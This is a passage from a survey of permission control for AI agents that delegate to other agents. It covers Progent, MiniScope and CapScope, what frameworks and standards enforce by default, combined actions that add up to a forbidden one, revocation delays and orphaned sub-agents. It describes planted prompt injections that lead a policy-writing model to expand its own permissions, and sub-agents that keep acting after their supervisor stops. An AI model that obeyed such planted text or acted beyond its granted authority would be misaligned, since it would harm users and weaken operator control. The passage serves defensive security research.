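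The AgentDojo figure may slightly overstate Progent's performance, because its released code had disabled two attack tasks. Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on a system with a coordinator and six sub-agents. But Shi and colleagues applied one policy to the whole group, so this result does not show that a model can write suitable permissions for each agent.

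Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, want to avoid both hand-written policies, which require security expertise, and reliance on a language model to confine an agent, which offers no rigorous guarantee. Their system reconstructs which OAuth permissions contain others, then uses an integer program to choose among them. In general, such a program gives each permission *s* a cost *c*(*s*) and sets *x*(*s*) to 1 if the grant includes it and 0 otherwise. It then minimises

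the sum of *c*(*s*) × *x*(*s*) over all permissions,

as long as the chosen permissions cover every call the task needs. This makes the choice systematic, but someone has to set the costs, and the program has to know which calls the task needs.

Permissions can also outlast the step that needed them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal throughout a task. In the Progent example, the agent no longer needs to post to Slack once it has posted the summary. Removing that permission would narrow the agent's privileges, so Progent could do it without anyone's approval, provided the model proposed it.

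### When the policy writer reads untrusted text

The model that updates Progent's policy reads the results of tool calls, including any text an attacker planted in them. Surapani and colleagues describe a circular problem in systems where a model writes its own permissions, since a manipulated prompt could lead it to grant itself more authority. Using a separate model to write the policy doesn't solve this if that model reads the same text.

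Progent's solver can detect that a policy has expanded, but it can't determine whether the user would want the expansion. Alice's list and the stranger's instruction both arrive by email, and both require new permissions. The outcome therefore depends on who or what approves expansions.

If the software refuses every expansion of permissions, the stranger gets nothing but the agent can't carry out Alice's list, while approving every expansion leaves the solver's check with no effect. Shi and colleagues used automatic approval for their main results, to represent a careless user. The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore shows that GPT-4o usually wrote good policies despite the benchmark's planted text, but it doesn't test the guarantee that permissions can only shrink.

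When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. This is probably close to a best case, since the volunteers in the study of approval prompts did much worse.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that people would not have to approve many. But a task can involve several updates. If each of ten updates independently had a 6% chance of being an expansion, the chance of at least one request for approval would be

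1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

The researchers had also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance, which reduces the number of requests. An operator that also restricts reading should expect more requests.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets permission limits before the model sees any untrusted text. A model predicts what the task will need without access to project files or tool results. Software validates the prediction and turns it into a limit on permissions for the whole task. When the agent later delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, which must stay within that limit.

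An attacker's text cannot expand permissions that are fixed in advance, but those permissions may leave out something the task turns out to need, as CaMeL's fixed plans often did.

These results favour a compromise. Software could set an upper limit on permissions from the user's own words, let a model narrow them freely within that limit, and send any request to exceed it to a person. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* similarly argues that an agent's authority must be able to change, but that more consequential changes should be harder to make. For common jobs, Surapani and colleagues suggest pre-approved templates, which are less flexible but easier to check.

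### What frameworks and standards enforce

A well-written grant protects nothing unless software enforces it. *Delegation Without Trust*, the August 2026 paper that introduced the broker described earlier, surveys what four widely used systems provide by default. Dantuluri and Sundi judged those defaults against eight requirements, including narrowing permissions at each hop and making access decisions outside the model.

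Three of the systems, the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly covered the requirements, with tokens that are short-lived and tied to one server. However, it does not narrow permissions between agents or record a delegation chain, and Dantuluri and Sundi rated it vulnerable to confused deputies.

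The study ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. It assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. The results apply only to default settings. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks.

Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026) reports a similar result for LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked the arguments of each call, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. The two studies overlap only on LangGraph, so the June study does not confirm the ratings of CrewAI and AutoGen.

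Dantuluri and Sundi also rated nine standards and token formats. These include the ones already described, OpenID Connect (a login standard), SPIFFE (which gives running programs an identity), and mutual TLS and DPoP (which tie a token to its holder's key).

| Requirement | Meets it | Partly meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority at every hop to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
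| Let each hop only narrow permissions | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| Tie each token to the program that holds it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | None |
| Make revocation reach every enforcement point promptly | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
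| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Make access decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements, and even all nine combined would only partly cover revocation and logging. These ratings are the researchers' reading of the specifications, and some are uncertain. For example, in the survey of frameworks, MCP partly covers key replacement and revocation but not logging, while in the survey of standards it partly covers logging but not the other two.

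### What operators have deployed

The large cloud platforms check agents' permissions outside the model. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, where each agent runs under a service role and Amazon's access-control system evaluates every call. An operator can therefore limit an agent to named actions and resources. But the role does not identify the user, and when one agent calls another, the second uses the permissions its role already has, not a narrower version of what the user delegated. They report that Google's and Microsoft's platforms follow the same pattern.

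Documentation shows which controls exist but not how many customers use them. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists common mistakes, including giving agents every available tool, relying on agents' own judgement, and failing to pass on the user's identity. Microsoft (2026) wrote in July that organisations were deploying agents faster than their authorisation models were evolving. Both companies sell products in this area, though neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate its customers' mistakes.

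*Delegation Without Trust* cites a 2026 study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, which found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. For many operators, the immediate problem is therefore to establish any access control at all, before narrowing permissions.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

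Even correct tokens and reliable checks can fail if software evaluates each action separately. If the payment system checks each payment separately, Maria's agents can exceed her limit of 10,000 euros by making two payments of 6,000.

The same thing can happen with information. Suppose an agent may see average salaries but not individual ones. If the average for a team of ten is 50,000 euros, and the average for the nine people other than Ben is 49,000, then Ben's salary is

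10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000 = 59,000 euros.

Database researchers have spent decades studying attacks that infer private information by combining data. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse because their purpose is to combine information from many sources. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out relationships that none of those sources reveals on its own. Methods that protect statistical databases, such as adding noise to the answers, are hard to apply to a mixture of emails and documents.

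A running total can stop the split payment if all the agents share it, but information has no equivalent total. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits what an agent may learn in total from a task. Information-flow control and provenance records came closest, because they can track which sources contributed to a result, but they can't determine what the result reveals.

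Operators can forbid some combinations of permissions in advance. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) uses a permission ceiling for each role, a classifier for each task, and rules against holding certain permissions together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how permissions held by different agents might combine, so that an operator can redesign risky combinations or require approval for them. This matters for delegation because an agent that can read private files and one that can send email may each look safe alone, even when the combination is risky.

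Rules that restrict combinations of tools are hard to write for large systems. A system with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Many dangerous combinations are also routine. For example, a support agent has to read a customer's record and then write to that customer.

### Cancelled tasks and orphaned sub-agents

A permission can become inappropriate after an agent receives it. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels the task after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, even if the agent has stored its credentials. The test also covers a query that is already running when the user cancels.

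Short-lived tokens limit how long access lasts after a user cancels it, but a delegation chain can extend that time. Suppose that tokens last five minutes and the authorisation server doesn't check for cancellation when agents exchange them. An agent gets a token just before the user cancels. A second agent exchanges that token for a new one just before it expires, and a third agent does the same with the second token. The last token then expires almost 15 minutes after the cancellation. To prevent this, the server can check the original grant at each exchange, or make each new token expire no later than the one before.

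Agents also need to learn when a permission has been revoked or a task cancelled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a revocation interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start of a long task can't detect a later one. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that work queues make this harder, because a sub-agent may start its part of a job after the user has cancelled the whole task. DelegateGuard would refuse the late sub-agent's actions. But no system can recall an email that an agent has already sent, so irreversible steps need a check immediately beforehand.

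Sub-agents can also keep working after their supervisor has stopped. Nobody has revoked their permissions, so their tokens remain valid, and the operator may not know they are still running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a supervisor shut down its sub-agents when it shuts down, and that each sub-agent have a time limit. It also suggests caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use, which reduce the damage if the other measures fail.

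The time limit matters because a crashed supervisor can't send a shutdown signal. It should apply to the sub-agent's credentials as well as to the program, so that a sub-agent that keeps running can't keep acting. The limit still has to be long enough for the job, so an orphaned sub-agent with a long task could do a lot before the time runs out.

### Chains that cross organisations

Inside a company, one administrator can usually issue permissions, set policy and revoke access. When a chain includes another organisation, each organisation holds only some of these powers. For example, if Maria's payments agent uses an outside bank through identity chaining, the bank issues its own token in return for a signed statement from her company.

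The company decides what to say about Maria, while the bank issues the final token and decides what the token permits. If the company later withdraws her right to make payments, it can refuse to sign new statements, but it can't cancel the bank's token. The bank has to check with the company, receive a notice from it, or wait for the token to expire.

The two organisations may also use the same words differently. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a field called "authorised" can mean different things to each side even if both use the same message format. One company might mean that a manager has approved the budget, while the other takes it as permission to send the money. This makes it difficult to verify that permissions have narrowed, because the receiving organisation has to compare permissions written in two vocabularies.

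The same framework gives an example of how an outdated limit can lead to a binding deal. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again before the deal would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

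Investigating such a failure requires records from both sides. Under the framework, each organisation should sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a shared log. The signature stops the organisation from later denying that it made a record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. Surapani and colleagues add that organisations must decide how much of the chain to reveal, since a full record could expose private information about employees and customers.

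There is little evidence in 2026 of agents delegating to agents at other companies. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation in the sources they reviewed, so they assessed an invented one, which met none of their seven requirements. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes commercial agents that already deal with other companies, such as Pactum's, which negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's, which book freight carriers. People still represent the suppliers and most of the carriers.

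Some companies may already be part of such chains without knowing it. A customer-service agent built to talk to people can receive a request from a customer's AI browser or personal agent. The company then has an outside agent in its system that it did not choose and can't inspect or shut down.
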